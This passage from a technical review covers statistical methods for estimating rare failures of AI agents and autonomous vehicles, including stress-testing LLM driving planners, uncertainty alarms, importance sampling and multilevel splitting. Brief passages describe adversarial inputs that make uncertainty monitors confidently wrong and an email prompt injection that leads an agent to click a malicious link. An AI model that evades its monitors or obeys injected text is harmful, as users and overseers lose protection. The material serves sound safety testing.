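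A miss rate counts every harmful error below the alarm threshold, including those that an accurate confidence score would lead a tester to expect, so the ratio does not estimate R. It can show whether a search has learned where the signal is wrong, but only if the signal can be read as a probability of error. Applying adversarial distance to an agent would also require defining a small change to a command or a screen, which is harder than measuring a change in pixels.

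### Stress-testing planners built on language models

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied AST to four small open language models (3 to 14 billion parameters) that drive a simulated car on a motorway. At each step, the model reads a text description of nearby vehicles and chooses to speed up, slow down, change lanes left or right, or carry on. When the researchers altered the descriptions by hand, shuffling the order of the details was enough to change many decisions.

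The automated search freezes the traffic at one moment and changes only what the model reads. It has nine possible alterations:

- ask for a cautious or an aggressive driving style (two alterations);
- remove every vehicle's position, speed, acceleration or lane (four);
- remove the worked examples from the prompt;
- add random noise to the measurements;
- shuffle the order of the details.

These combine into 240 prompt settings, each with one driving style and at least one type of measurement left in. The search arranges the settings in a perturbation tree, where each branch adds one alteration. At each new setting, it prompts the model for five decisions and stores them. Monte Carlo tree search, the method used for the aircraft in the previous section, selects which branch to extend. The reward for an alteration is the increase in an "undesirability" score from one setting to the next.

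The researchers tried three such scores. Two measure how much the five decisions disagree. If the model chooses action a in a share f(a) of the five answers, then

entropy = −Σ f(a) · log f(a) / log 5

action diversity = Π (1 − f(a)) / 0.8⁵

The sum and the product run over the five possible actions, and both scores range from 0, when all five answers agree, to 1, when all differ. Diversity rises faster at first. If one answer differs from the other four, entropy is 0.31 and diversity is 0.48. The third score measures harm. It is the negative of the simulator's average reward for the five actions, and that reward increases with speed and falls after a collision.

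Chakraborty and colleagues built trees for 20 dissimilar traffic scenes per model, leaving out DeepSeek-R1 because it was slow. In the full trees built with the diversity score, Llama 3.2 gave three or more different answers in 60% of the settings, Dolphin 3.0 in 52% and Qwen 3.0, the most capable of the three, in 24%. Smaller trees covering about a quarter of the settings gave similar shares. They conclude that a partial search is an efficient substitute for a full one. But a random quarter of the settings should also give similar shares, so these figures do not show that the search was good at finding uncertain decisions.

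The trees also helped predict in which new scenes a model would be inconsistent, although the AUROC ranged from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.88. The harm score had mixed results. For Llama, it tended to uncover more settings in which the model was consistent but chose a different action than elsewhere. In test drives with Qwen, prompts chosen with this score led to high speeds and some crashes, but the researchers could not cause collisions reliably, which they attribute to having only 20 scenes. The score also covers only one step ahead and rewards speed, so an action can score well even if it soon leads to a crash.

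Entropy and diversity reward the search for finding uncertain decisions, which an alarm based on disagreement would catch. Such an alarm would miss cases in which all five answers agree on a harmful action. One of Llama's safety-critical scenes shows how this could happen. All five answers were to accelerate under two settings with an aggressive driving style, and all five were to slow down under a setting with a cautious style. Entropy was zero each time, so the alarm would not have gone off, whichever decision was wrong.

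A joint search would need no extra calls to the model, because the same five answers determine both harm and entropy. The reward could count the harm score only when entropy is below the alarm threshold. The reward would also need to include the probability of each alteration. The study left this out, so the adversary is penalized no more for losing a sensor than for reordering a sentence. Disagreement about what to do is also only a proxy for uncertainty about what an action will cause, because these planners choose actions without making a separate, checkable prediction of their effects.

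### Warnings before a simulated car leaves the road

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, measured something close to a miss rate. They tested a neural network that steers a simulated car from camera images and counted a failure each time the car left the road. The 265 failures fell into three groups: extreme weather or darkness; milder rain, fog and snow; and sunny weather with deliberately faulty networks.

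One signal was disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Another was dropout, which runs a single network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. The researchers compared these with two earlier methods. SelfOracle measures how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image, and ThirdEye uses maps of where the driving network attends in the image. The researchers set each alarm threshold using normal driving in sunshine. The table gives the share of failures each signal missed, averaged over the three groups.

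| Signal | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 0% | 1% | 16% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| SelfOracle | 6% | 21% | 36% |
| ThirdEye | 7% | 11% | 18% |

The last column matters most, because earlier work with the same simulator found that three seconds' warning is enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. Dropout missed about as few failures as the ensembles but raised far more false alarms. Averaged over the three warning times, only 37% of its alarms were correct, compared with 96% for the ensemble of 50.

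The ensembles missed no failures in extreme weather, even three seconds before the failure. At that same interval, they missed 21% to 30% of failures in milder weather and 13% to 19% of those with the faulty networks. As with the database agent, the signal worked best where the danger was easiest to see. A tester who provoked failures only with snowstorms and darkness would have concluded that the ensembles caught every failure.

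None of these figures is the miss rate for ordinary driving, because the researchers chose the weather and the faults, and the averages weight each group equally, however often such conditions occur on the road. Grewal and colleagues also report each signal at the threshold setting that gave it the best results on these same failures, which probably makes all the signals look somewhat better than they would on new ones.

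### Deliberately constructed errors

Someone who can alter a model's input can often produce a confident error on purpose. An adversarial image contains small, targeted changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier confidently wrong. An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate, by adjusting the input until the answer is wrong and the estimate is low. Against an ensemble, this means finding a change that pushes all the networks towards the same wrong answer. Such attacks work on many kinds of estimator, so a low uncertainty estimate does not guarantee that a prediction is right.

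Attacks do not show how often confident errors happen when nobody is trying to cause them. An attacker's input may be one that ordinary use would almost never produce, with a p(x) close to zero. Bennette and colleagues avoid this problem by using altered images only to decide which originals to check, so the errors they report are all in unaltered images.

The distinction is less clear for agents that read emails or web pages written by strangers. Chakraborty and colleagues mention attacks in which a phrase added to an email leads an agent to click a malicious link. Such attacks are part of real use for these agents, so the base distribution should include them as often as they occur.

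## Importance sampling: testing on skewed scenarios and correcting for the skew

Importance sampling, unlike the searches described so far, draws scenarios from a proposal distribution q whose probabilities the tester can calculate. This lets the tester multiply each result by its importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

### The estimator

Let F be the event whose probability the tester wants, such as a crash, a harmful misprediction or a miss. Let I(x) be 1 if F occurs in scenario x and 0 if it does not. The tester draws n scenarios from q, runs them and calculates

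estimate of P(F) = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · I(xᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true value. The proof takes two lines:

average of w(x) · I(x) under q = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · I(x)

= Σ p(x) · I(x) = P(F)

The sums run over all scenarios. Because q(x) cancels, the result holds for any proposal q that is positive wherever p(x) is positive and F can occur. If q(x) is zero for such a scenario, the test never samples its failures, and weighting cannot account for them.

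In the equal-numbers test of the database agent, each class of action made up a third of the tests. A routine action therefore has a weight of 0.989/0.333, or 2.97, an unusual action 0.03 and a hazardous one 0.003. With the expected 0.8, 40 and 200 misses, the estimate is

(0.8 × 2.967 + 40 × 0.03 + 200 × 0.003) / 30,000 = 0.000139

This is the true missed-harm frequency.

### How much a proposal saves

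An unbiased estimate can still vary so much from one test to the next that it is useless. For n independent draws,

variance = (1/n) · ( Σ p(x) · w(x) · I(x) − P(F)² )

The sum equals P(F) times w̄, where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that occur in real use. Dividing the standard error by P(F) gives

relative error = √( (w̄/P(F) − 1) / n )

In plain Monte Carlo every weight is 1, so this formula becomes the one from the first section. If w̄ is 0.01, the tester needs about a hundredth as many tests as plain Monte Carlo would.

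By this measure, the equal-numbers test is worse than random testing. Most misses in real use occur in routine actions, which have a weight of 2.97, so w̄ is 1.70. With 30,000 tests, the estimated missed-harm frequency has a relative error of 64%, compared with 49% for random testing. The equal-numbers test should find about 241 misses and random testing about four, but nearly all of the 241 come from classes that contribute little to the missed-harm frequency.

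A tester can cap the weights by drawing some scenarios from the base distribution itself. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a "defensive" mixture:

q(x) = α · s(x) + (1 − α) · p(x)

Here s is a distribution aimed at suspected failures and α is the share of tests drawn from it. Since q(x) is at least (1 − α) · p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). The mixture also meets the support condition automatically.

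The cap makes it possible to put a guaranteed upper limit on P(F). Ordinary confidence limits for a proportion do not apply to weighted results, so Dietrich and colleagues adapt a general inequality for bounded random variables. With probability at least 1 − β,

P(F) ≤ estimate + √( 2V · ln(2/β) / n ) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the cap. This guarantee is costly when a test finds nothing. If half the scenarios come from the base distribution and none fails, the 95% limit is about 17/n, whereas n clean random tests give 3/n.

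Dietrich and colleagues compared their limit with an ordinary one based on random tests. For a car braking behind another, their limit approached the true failure probability much faster. For a simulated quadrotor, a million samples gave limits of 1.38% and 1.43%, against a true value of about 1.37%. The region they targeted contained only some of the quadrotor's failures.

### The ideal proposal

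Suppose first that each scenario always ends the same way. The best proposal is then the base distribution restricted to the failures:

q*(x) = p(x) · I(x) / P(F)

Every scenario drawn from the ideal proposal fails, and every weight equals P(F), so a single test gives P(F) exactly. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because writing it down requires knowing P(F) and every scenario that fails. Practical methods try to approximate it.

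In practice a tester rarely controls everything that affects the outcome. A language model that picks its words at random can handle the same request well on one run and badly on the next. Let x now stand only for what the tester controls, and let f(x) be the probability that a test of x ends in failure. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best proposal in this case is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). The part of the variance that depends on q is the average of w²f under q. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so

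average of w²f under q ≥ (average of w√f under q)² = (average of √f under p)²

The right-hand side does not depend on q. The two sides are equal when w√f is the same for every scenario, which makes q proportional to p√f.

The square root shifts tests towards scenarios that fail only occasionally. If two scenarios are equally common, and one always fails while the other fails 1% of the time, the ideal proposal tests the second a tenth as often as the first. Without the square root, it would test the second a hundredth as often. When outcomes are deterministic, f is either 0 or 1, so the square root changes nothing and the formula reduces to q*.

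If the tester of the database agent can choose only the class of each action, the ideal proposal for estimating the missed-harm frequency is 92% routine, 6.6% unusual and 1.5% hazardous. It reaches a 10% relative error with about 478,000 tests, compared with 720,000 for random testing. Choosing by class can't save more than this third or so of the tests, because the classes are too coarse. If the tester discovers that all the routine misses come from an identifiable 1% of routine actions, such as price updates that touch archived orders, the ideal proposal can target those actions and needs only about 14,000 tests, a much larger saving than choosing by class gives.

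### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal in rounds. The tester chooses a family of distributions with adjustable settings, and a score that shows how close each run came to failure. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw scenarios from the current proposal and run them.
2. Set an interim threshold that only the most dangerous few per cent of the runs pass. Once that would go beyond the real definition of failure, use the real definition.
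3. Give each run that passes the threshold its weight p(x)/q(x), and discard the rest.
4. Choose the settings that make the weighted runs most probable, and use them for the next proposal.

The fourth step chooses the new proposal q that maximises Σ w(xᵢ) · log q(xᵢ), where the sum covers the runs that passed. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the ideal proposal for the interim threshold. The divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

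In an invented example, x measures how sharply another driver cuts in and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The car crashes when x is 14 or more, which happens about once in 1.2 million cut-ins. The proposals are exponential distributions with other means, and each round keeps the most dangerous 10% of runs. If we ignore sampling noise, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Share of runs that crash | Interim threshold | Mean of the next proposal |
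|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00008% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.4% | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 20% | 14 | 15 |
| Final test | 15 | 39% | – | – |

The first round doesn't need to include a crash, because the sharpest cut-ins already show which way to shift the proposal distribution. The final proposal gives a 10% relative error with about 1,900 tests, while plain Monte Carlo would need 120 million.

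### A highway test with 500 dimensions

The savings are much smaller when a scenario has hundreds of variables. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a self-driving car among five other vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of motorway in California. Their base distribution covers the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and how the other drivers behave. To model the other drivers, they trained neural networks to imitate traffic recorded on the same road. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the 404 numbers in the networks' last layer, so each draw produces a slightly different driving style.

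O'Kelly and colleagues scored each run by its shortest time to collision, measured from the centre of the car. They ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations for a car that steers by laser scanner, keeping the most dangerous 1% from each round. They then drew 100,000 new scenarios from the best proposal. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors. The column headings are the times to collision, in seconds, that count as dangerous.

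| Method | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Plain Monte Carlo, 100,000 runs | 20 ± 14 | 100 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The method helps with the rarest events but has no advantage at 0.20 seconds. At 0.19 seconds, its estimate is about 2.5 standard errors below the estimate from the large random sample, a larger gap than chance would usually produce.

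O'Kelly and colleagues describe their method as 2 to 20 times faster than plain Monte Carlo, based on the number of dangerous runs each produced. For the laser-guided car, the variance fell by a factor of 2 to 16. Neither figure includes the 500,000 simulations used to learn the proposal. About 160,000 random runs would have matched the method's standard error at 0.14 seconds, so for a single estimate it needed more simulations than plain Monte Carlo. The method did better on a second car, which steers by camera, because learning took only 20,000 simulations. Matching its most precise result there would have taken between 180,000 and 340,000 random runs, while the method used 70,000 simulations in all, including learning.

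Under the learned proposal, the other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The proposal also produced many sideswipes. Measured from the centre of the car, a sideswipe gives a shorter time to collision than a head-on or rear-end crash, so the choice of score affected which accidents the method favoured.

### Lane changes

Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed by far more when a few variables determine the outcome. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, studied cars that cut in front of an automated vehicle. They started from 403,581 lane changes recorded on ordinary drives in Michigan and kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing. They described each lane change with three variables: the speed of the car changing lanes, the distance between the cars and the time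 to collision. The tested vehicle was a computer model with cruise control and automatic emergency braking.

In the study, normal driving would have taken 2,000 to 20,000 times as many miles as the tests to measure the same events. For near misses, which the study calls conflicts, the ratio was about 2,770, but the number of simulated lane changes fell only by a factor of 16, from 5,900 to 364. The rest of the reduction came from skipping the 7.6 miles of uneventful driving between one such lane change and the next. Someone testing an agent gets a similar reduction by starting each test just before a risky action instead of replaying the whole session.

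Importance sampling saves more simulations when the event is rarer. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) estimated the probability of a crash at 7.4 in 10 million lane changes. The method divided the range of each variable into pieces and gave each piece its own adjustable distribution. The estimate took 7,840 simulations on average, compared with 12,320 for a proposal distribution without the pieces and about 55 million for plain Monte Carlo. Learning the proposal took another 24,000 simulations, which reduces the saving over plain Monte Carlo from a factor of 7,000 to about 1,700.

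Huang and colleagues also describe how the method can violate the support condition without anyone noticing. If a piece happens to contain no crashes in one round, the update sets its probability to zero, and later rounds never sample it again. They prevent this by giving every piece a minimum probability, such as 0.01.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

The cross-entropy method needs a score that improves as a run gets closer to failure, but many tests give only a pass or a fail. If the system almost never fails such a test, every run in the first round will probably pass, leaving the method nothing to learn from.

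When a few numbers describe each test, a statistical model can predict the results of tests that haven't been run. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a neural network that looks for a runway in camera images. Two numbers, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, determine each simulated image. The statistical model predicts the probability of failure for every combination of the two, along with its own uncertainty. Each round adds three tests: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one drawn from the predicted failures in proportion to p(x). Importance sampling on the model then gives an estimate of the failure probability. This step takes almost no compute, but any errors in the model carry over to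 the estimate. Developers of an autonomous cargo aircraft have used the method to supplement their certification work with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

Uesato and colleagues collected failures from weaker versions of the agent under test. An agent fails more often early in its training, and often in ways related to its later failures. They used data from past training runs to train a network to predict the probability of failure from three inputs: the starting conditions, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure had added to the agent's actions.

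The network's predictions can be far too high or too low overall without biasing the estimate, since only their relative sizes affect the proposal. Suppose g(x) is the predicted probability of failure. The tester draws a scenario from the base distribution p, keeps it with probability √g(x), and runs the agent only on the scenarios kept. Each kept scenario gets the weight c/√g(x), where c is the average of √g over p. Since p(x) cancels, the tester only needs to draw scenarios from p and never has to calculate p(x). For an AI agent, a large random sample of logged sessions could supply these scenarios. But g must be positive wherever the agent can fail, and the method works poorly if the final agent fails in ways that the weaker ones did not.

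Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of trained agent in simulation, five of each. One drives round a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. The other is the humanoid from the first section, which starts from a random standing pose and fails if it falls. To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. They used the weighted method to estimate the failure rate. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability.

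| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The search was 27 times faster in driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, including the time to train the predictor. A simpler approach, rerunning the starting poses that had made the humanoid fall during training, took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one of the five agents it found none, because the agent had learned to cope with those poses.

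### Why estimating a rate saves less than finding a failure

The fastest way to find a failure is to test the most dangerous scenario repeatedly, however rarely it occurs in real use. Estimating the failure rate also requires covering common scenarios, where failures are spread thinly. For the database agent, 2% of tests on hazardous actions produce a miss, so finding one takes about 50 tests instead of 7,200, a 144-fold reduction. For estimating the missed-harm frequency, the best choice of classes reduces the number of tests by a factor of only 1.5 compared with random testing, because most misses occur in routine actions.

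An imperfect predictor also harms an estimate more than a search. A search can still succeed when the predictor overlooks one kind of failure, as long as it finds another. But failures to which the predictor assigns a low probability appear rarely in an estimate and with large weights, which raises the variance. Uesato and colleagues take their savings of 14 and 34 times as evidence that the predictor had not badly undersampled any kind of failure. They could check this because they had measured the true rates separately, with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones.

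Someone without such a check can run plain Monte Carlo alongside the weighted method and use the plain estimate if the plain run finds several failures. Running both takes at most about twice as many tests as plain Monte Carlo alone.

The weighted estimates also helped to choose between versions of the humanoid. Of 50 versions saved during training, 36 never fell in random testing, so random testing could not rank them. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was at least three times more reliable than the one chosen by random testing.

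### Changing the traffic at critical moments

Weights become less reliable as scenarios get longer. If a run has 200 steps and the tester skews every one, the weight is a product of 200 ratios, and a small difference at each step can make the product enormous or tiny. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) avoids most of this problem by skewing very few steps. The vehicles around the autonomous one normally drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at certain critical moments a selected vehicle may make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability set by a neural network. Only those moments affect the weight, because p and q are equal everywhere else.

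The network learns from a reward based on the variance formula. The reward is zero for a run without a crash and, for a run with one, minus the product of two weights, one for the proposal the network is learning and one for the fixed proposal that generates the training runs. The average reward equals minus the average of w² · I under the learned proposal, so maximising it minimises the variance.

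Most driving involves no danger, and training on it adds mainly noise. "Dense" refers to removing these uncritical moments from the training data and joining up the rest. In a related task, where a network was trained to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and training succeeded only with the reduced data.

In the basic test, a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed in 0.32% of runs under the skewed traffic and 0.000016% under normal traffic, a factor of about 20,000. The number of runs needed for a given precision fell from 190 million to 91,000, a factor of about 2,100. The two factors would have been equal if every crash had carried the same weight, but the uneven weights made the reduction in runs about a tenth as large. At a simulated roundabout in Germany, the number of runs needed fell by a factor of about 2,400. Feng and colleagues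 also drove a real car on two test tracks, feeding it simulated traffic that its software treated as real.

The training runs have to come from a separate, fixed proposal. When the researchers generated them from the proposal that the network was still learning, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. This is probably because crashes that the proposal stops generating can't reduce the reward, however large their weights would have been.

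*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar problem when the proposal relies on a stand-in for the tested car. It built proposals from simple driver models in simulated overtaking. With a proposal based on a very cautious driver model, the estimate did not converge to the true crash rate of a less cautious car, because the proposal left out situations in which only the less cautious car would crash. A mixture based on three driver models gave the right rate for all three tested cars, with 27 to 36 times fewer tests than normal traffic required. Adjusting the mixture to each car raised this to 43 to 46 times fewer.

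### A stress-testing adversary as the proposal

Adaptive stress testing (AST) can also supply a proposal, provided that the tester can calculate the probability of every disturbance it draws. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, do this at NASA. They first train an adversary to find likely failures. At each step of a new run, the proposal then draws a disturbance from one of two distributions:

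- with probability ε, the ordinary distribution of disturbances;
- with probability 1 − ε, the same distribution moved so that its centre is the disturbance the adversary recommends.

The moved distribution keeps the natural spread of the disturbances, so the runs vary around the failures the adversary found instead of repeating them. Both distributions have known formulas, so the weight is easy to calculate.

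They tested the method on a problem with a known failure probability of 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. An object moves along a runway at constant speed while random disturbances push it sideways, and it fails if it drifts too far from the centre. After 25,000 training runs, 10 million samples gave an estimate of 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 20 trillion runs for the same standard error. Even so, the standard error is 42% of the estimate, which means the weights were very uneven.

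Mixing in the ordinary distribution at every step limits the weights much less than the defensive mixture described earlier. Each step can multiply the weight by as much as 1/ε, so if ε is one half, the cap after 20 steps is 2²⁰, or about a million. If the tester instead decided once, at the start of each run, whether to use the adversary, the cap would be 2.

Lipkis and Agogino also trained an adversary against ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. The adversary produced a near-collision in 97% of runs, which again is not a failure rate. In later work they replaced importance sampling with Markov chain Monte Carlo, partly to avoid unstable weights. This method starts from a failure found by the adversary and makes a long series of random changes to it, accepting or rejecting each change so that failures appear in proportion to their real probabilities.

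## Multilevel splitting: reaching rare failures in stages

A good proposal distribution is hard to write down when a run has many steps or failures arise in many unrelated ways. Multilevel splitting doesn't need one. It starts from runs drawn at random from the base distribution, copies those that come closest to failure, and lets the copies develop differently. The idea is as old as importance sampling. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces it to unpublished work by John von Neumann on the Manhattan Project and dates the modern version, which sets its stages automatically, to 2007.

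### One round

The tester needs a score s(x) that rises as a run gets closer to failure and reaches a known final level when the run fails. After simulating N runs from the base distribution, the tester repeats these steps:

1. Score every run.
2. Set a threshold that only the top share of runs reach, such as the top tenth. Once that would go beyond the final level, use the final level and stop after counting the failures.
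3. Drop the runs below the threshold.
4. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N runs again.
5. Make the copies diverge.

How the copies are made to diverge depends on whether chance plays a part during a run. If it does, each copy returns to the moment when the original first crossed the threshold, and the simulator continues from there with new random numbers. This requires a simulator that can restore or exactly replay an earlier moment. If the starting scenario determines the whole run, a rerun would only repeat the original, so the tester makes small random changes to the scenario and rejects any that take the score below the threshold. These changes use Markov chain Monte Carlo, described at the end of the previous section, so that the scenarios keep their natural proportions. Engineers call this second version subset simulation.

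The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each stage:

P(F) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(F | s ≥ L₍K−1₎)

Here L₁, L₂ and so on are the thresholds, and K is the number of stages.

Suppose the true probability is 1 in 100,000. Five stages that each keep one tenth of the runs give the right answer, 0.1⁵. With 1,000 runs per stage, each stage's estimated share has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. If the stages are independent, these squared errors add up to about 0.045, so the final estimate has a relative error of √0.045, or about 21%. Plain Monte Carlo with the same 5,000 runs would produce 0.05 failures on average and have a relative error of about 450%. It would need about 2.2 million runs to reach 21%.

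Making the event ten times rarer adds only one stage. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) express this as a squared relative error that grows with log(1/P(F)), where P(F) is the event's probability. For plain Monte Carlo, it grows with 1/P(F). Estimating a probability of 1 in 10 billion with a relative error of 30% would take ten stages, or 10,000 runs in total.

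Fixing the share of runs that survive each stage, rather than the thresholds, keeps the stages about equally difficult. *Model Checking as Control* (2015) notes that this minimises the error of the product. A larger share makes each factor easier to estimate but adds stages. With a smaller share, there are fewer stages, and each has more runs that can go in parallel.

The 21% is a best case because it assumes the copies are independent. In practice, a thousand copies of 100 survivors share much of their history, so they carry less information than a thousand separate runs. Using the same runs to choose each threshold and estimate the surviving share can also introduce a small bias. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N in subset simulation.

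*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often artificially generated prompts make Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). The first threshold was 878 tokens, which the longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses reached. The next two thresholds, set the same way, were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set of responses reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, and it took 3,700 prompts.

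### What the score has to do

Response length is a convenient score because it passes through every value on the way to 20,000. A pass-or-fail result has no intermediate values for splitting to use as stages, and this causes the same problem for the cross-entropy method. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the example of an agent whose tool calls together either delete important data or do not.

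The ideal score for an unfinished run would be the probability that it will end in failure, given everything so far. But at the start of the run, that is the probability the tester is trying to estimate. Training a model to predict it is also difficult, because ordinary runs contain so few failures. Wang and colleagues instead score an input by how close its embedding (the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent it) is to those of known failures. This requires labelled failures, which a search such as adaptive stress testing might supply.

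To estimate the missed-harm frequency, the score must rise both as harm gets closer and as the alarm gets further from going off. One way is to measure each condition separately and take the smaller value. Suppose that, for the database agent, harm means changing at least 1,000 records contrary to the agent's prediction, and that the alarm goes off at an uncertainty score of 0.5. The tester could use

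- harm margin = log₁₀(records wrongly changed / 1,000)
- alarm margin = 5 × (0.5 − uncertainty score)
- score = the smaller of the two

| Command | Records wrongly changed | Uncertainty score | Harm margin | Alarm margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price update that alters a few archived orders | 10 | 0.10 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Bulk deletion on the live system | 5,000,000 | 0.80 | 3.7 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
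| Price update that alters more archived orders | 100 | 0.30 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Price update that alters many archived orders | 3,000 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The last command is the only miss and the only one with a positive score. A score based on harm alone would fill the later stages with copies of the bulk deletion. The factor of 5 affects which near misses survive, but not which runs count as misses.

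In a session with many actions, the order of events matters too, because an alarm that sounds after the harm is no use. Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, can express a miss as "the alarm stays silent until harm occurs" and turn that into a score. The score at each step is the smaller of the current harm margin and the lowest alarm margin so far, and the score for the whole run is the highest of these step scores.

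Even this score fails if the harm happens all at once. A deletion that removes five million records in one step never passes through 10 or 100, so the score would also have to reflect earlier signs of danger, such as the agent opening the live database by mistake.

A score can also guide the search towards one kind of failure and away from others. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that when failures lie in several separate regions, the copies can get trapped in one part of the scenario space and give a wrong estimate. They address this by keeping runs in several directions at every stage.

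Suppose the database agent's score depends mainly on how dangerous a command looks, so hazardous actions rank above unusual ones and unusual ones above routine ones. After two stages that each keep the top tenth, the remaining 1% of actions includes all the hazardous ones, most of the unusual ones and no routine ones. Most tests would discard the routine actions before any of those actions produced a miss, giving an estimate of about 0.000056, or 40% of the true missed-harm frequency. A few tests would include a routine miss early on, and their estimates would be far too high.

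### A car changing lanes

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, tested splitting on a simulated car that must change lanes to avoid an obstacle. Each run lasts four seconds, divided into 40 steps. The starting positions and the other vehicles' behaviour are fixed, so the only randomness comes from errors in the car's perception. They generated these errors with a statistical model trained on the mistakes of a real laser-scanner detector.

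They expressed four traffic rules in Signal Temporal Logic and scored each run by how close it came to breaking a rule. For splitting, they started with 250 runs and dropped the 25 safest at each stage. For comparison, they tried plain Monte Carlo and two kinds of importance sampling. One used a fixed proposal in which the car failed to detect half the obstacles. The other learned a proposal by the cross-entropy method, in ten rounds of 250 runs. The table gives estimated violations per million runs, with the spread over repeated tests for plain Monte Carlo and splitting. The reference rates come from 100,000 random runs.

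| Rule | Reference rate | Plain Monte Carlo, 250 runs | Fixed proposal | Learned proposal | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9,100 | 12,000 ± 4,000 | 0.01 | 7 | 8,800 ± 6,200 |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 2,000 | 0 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 | 1,500 ± 2,100 |
| Do not hold up traffic | 3,600 | 0 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 | 4,700 ± 3,400 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 350 ± 1,800 |

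Splitting gave the closest estimates for the first three rules, while both importance samplers gave estimates that were far too low. As the learned proposal developed, more of its runs broke the third rule, yet the estimated probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that the proposal had come to favour a small set of unlikely failures. For the fourth rule, it stopped making progress after about six rounds and never found a violation.

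The comparison with plain Monte Carlo is less favourable to splitting than the table suggests, because splitting used more simulation. Splitting drops a tenth of the runs at each stage, so it needs about 53 stages to reach the third rule's rate. That takes nearly 1,600 runs, although most of them start partway through. Plain Monte Carlo with 1,600 full runs would have a relative error of about 42%, whereas the splitting estimates had a spread of 94% of the reference rate. The idealised formula predicts a spread of only 15%, so the copies were probably far from independent. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the unequal effort complicates the comparison.

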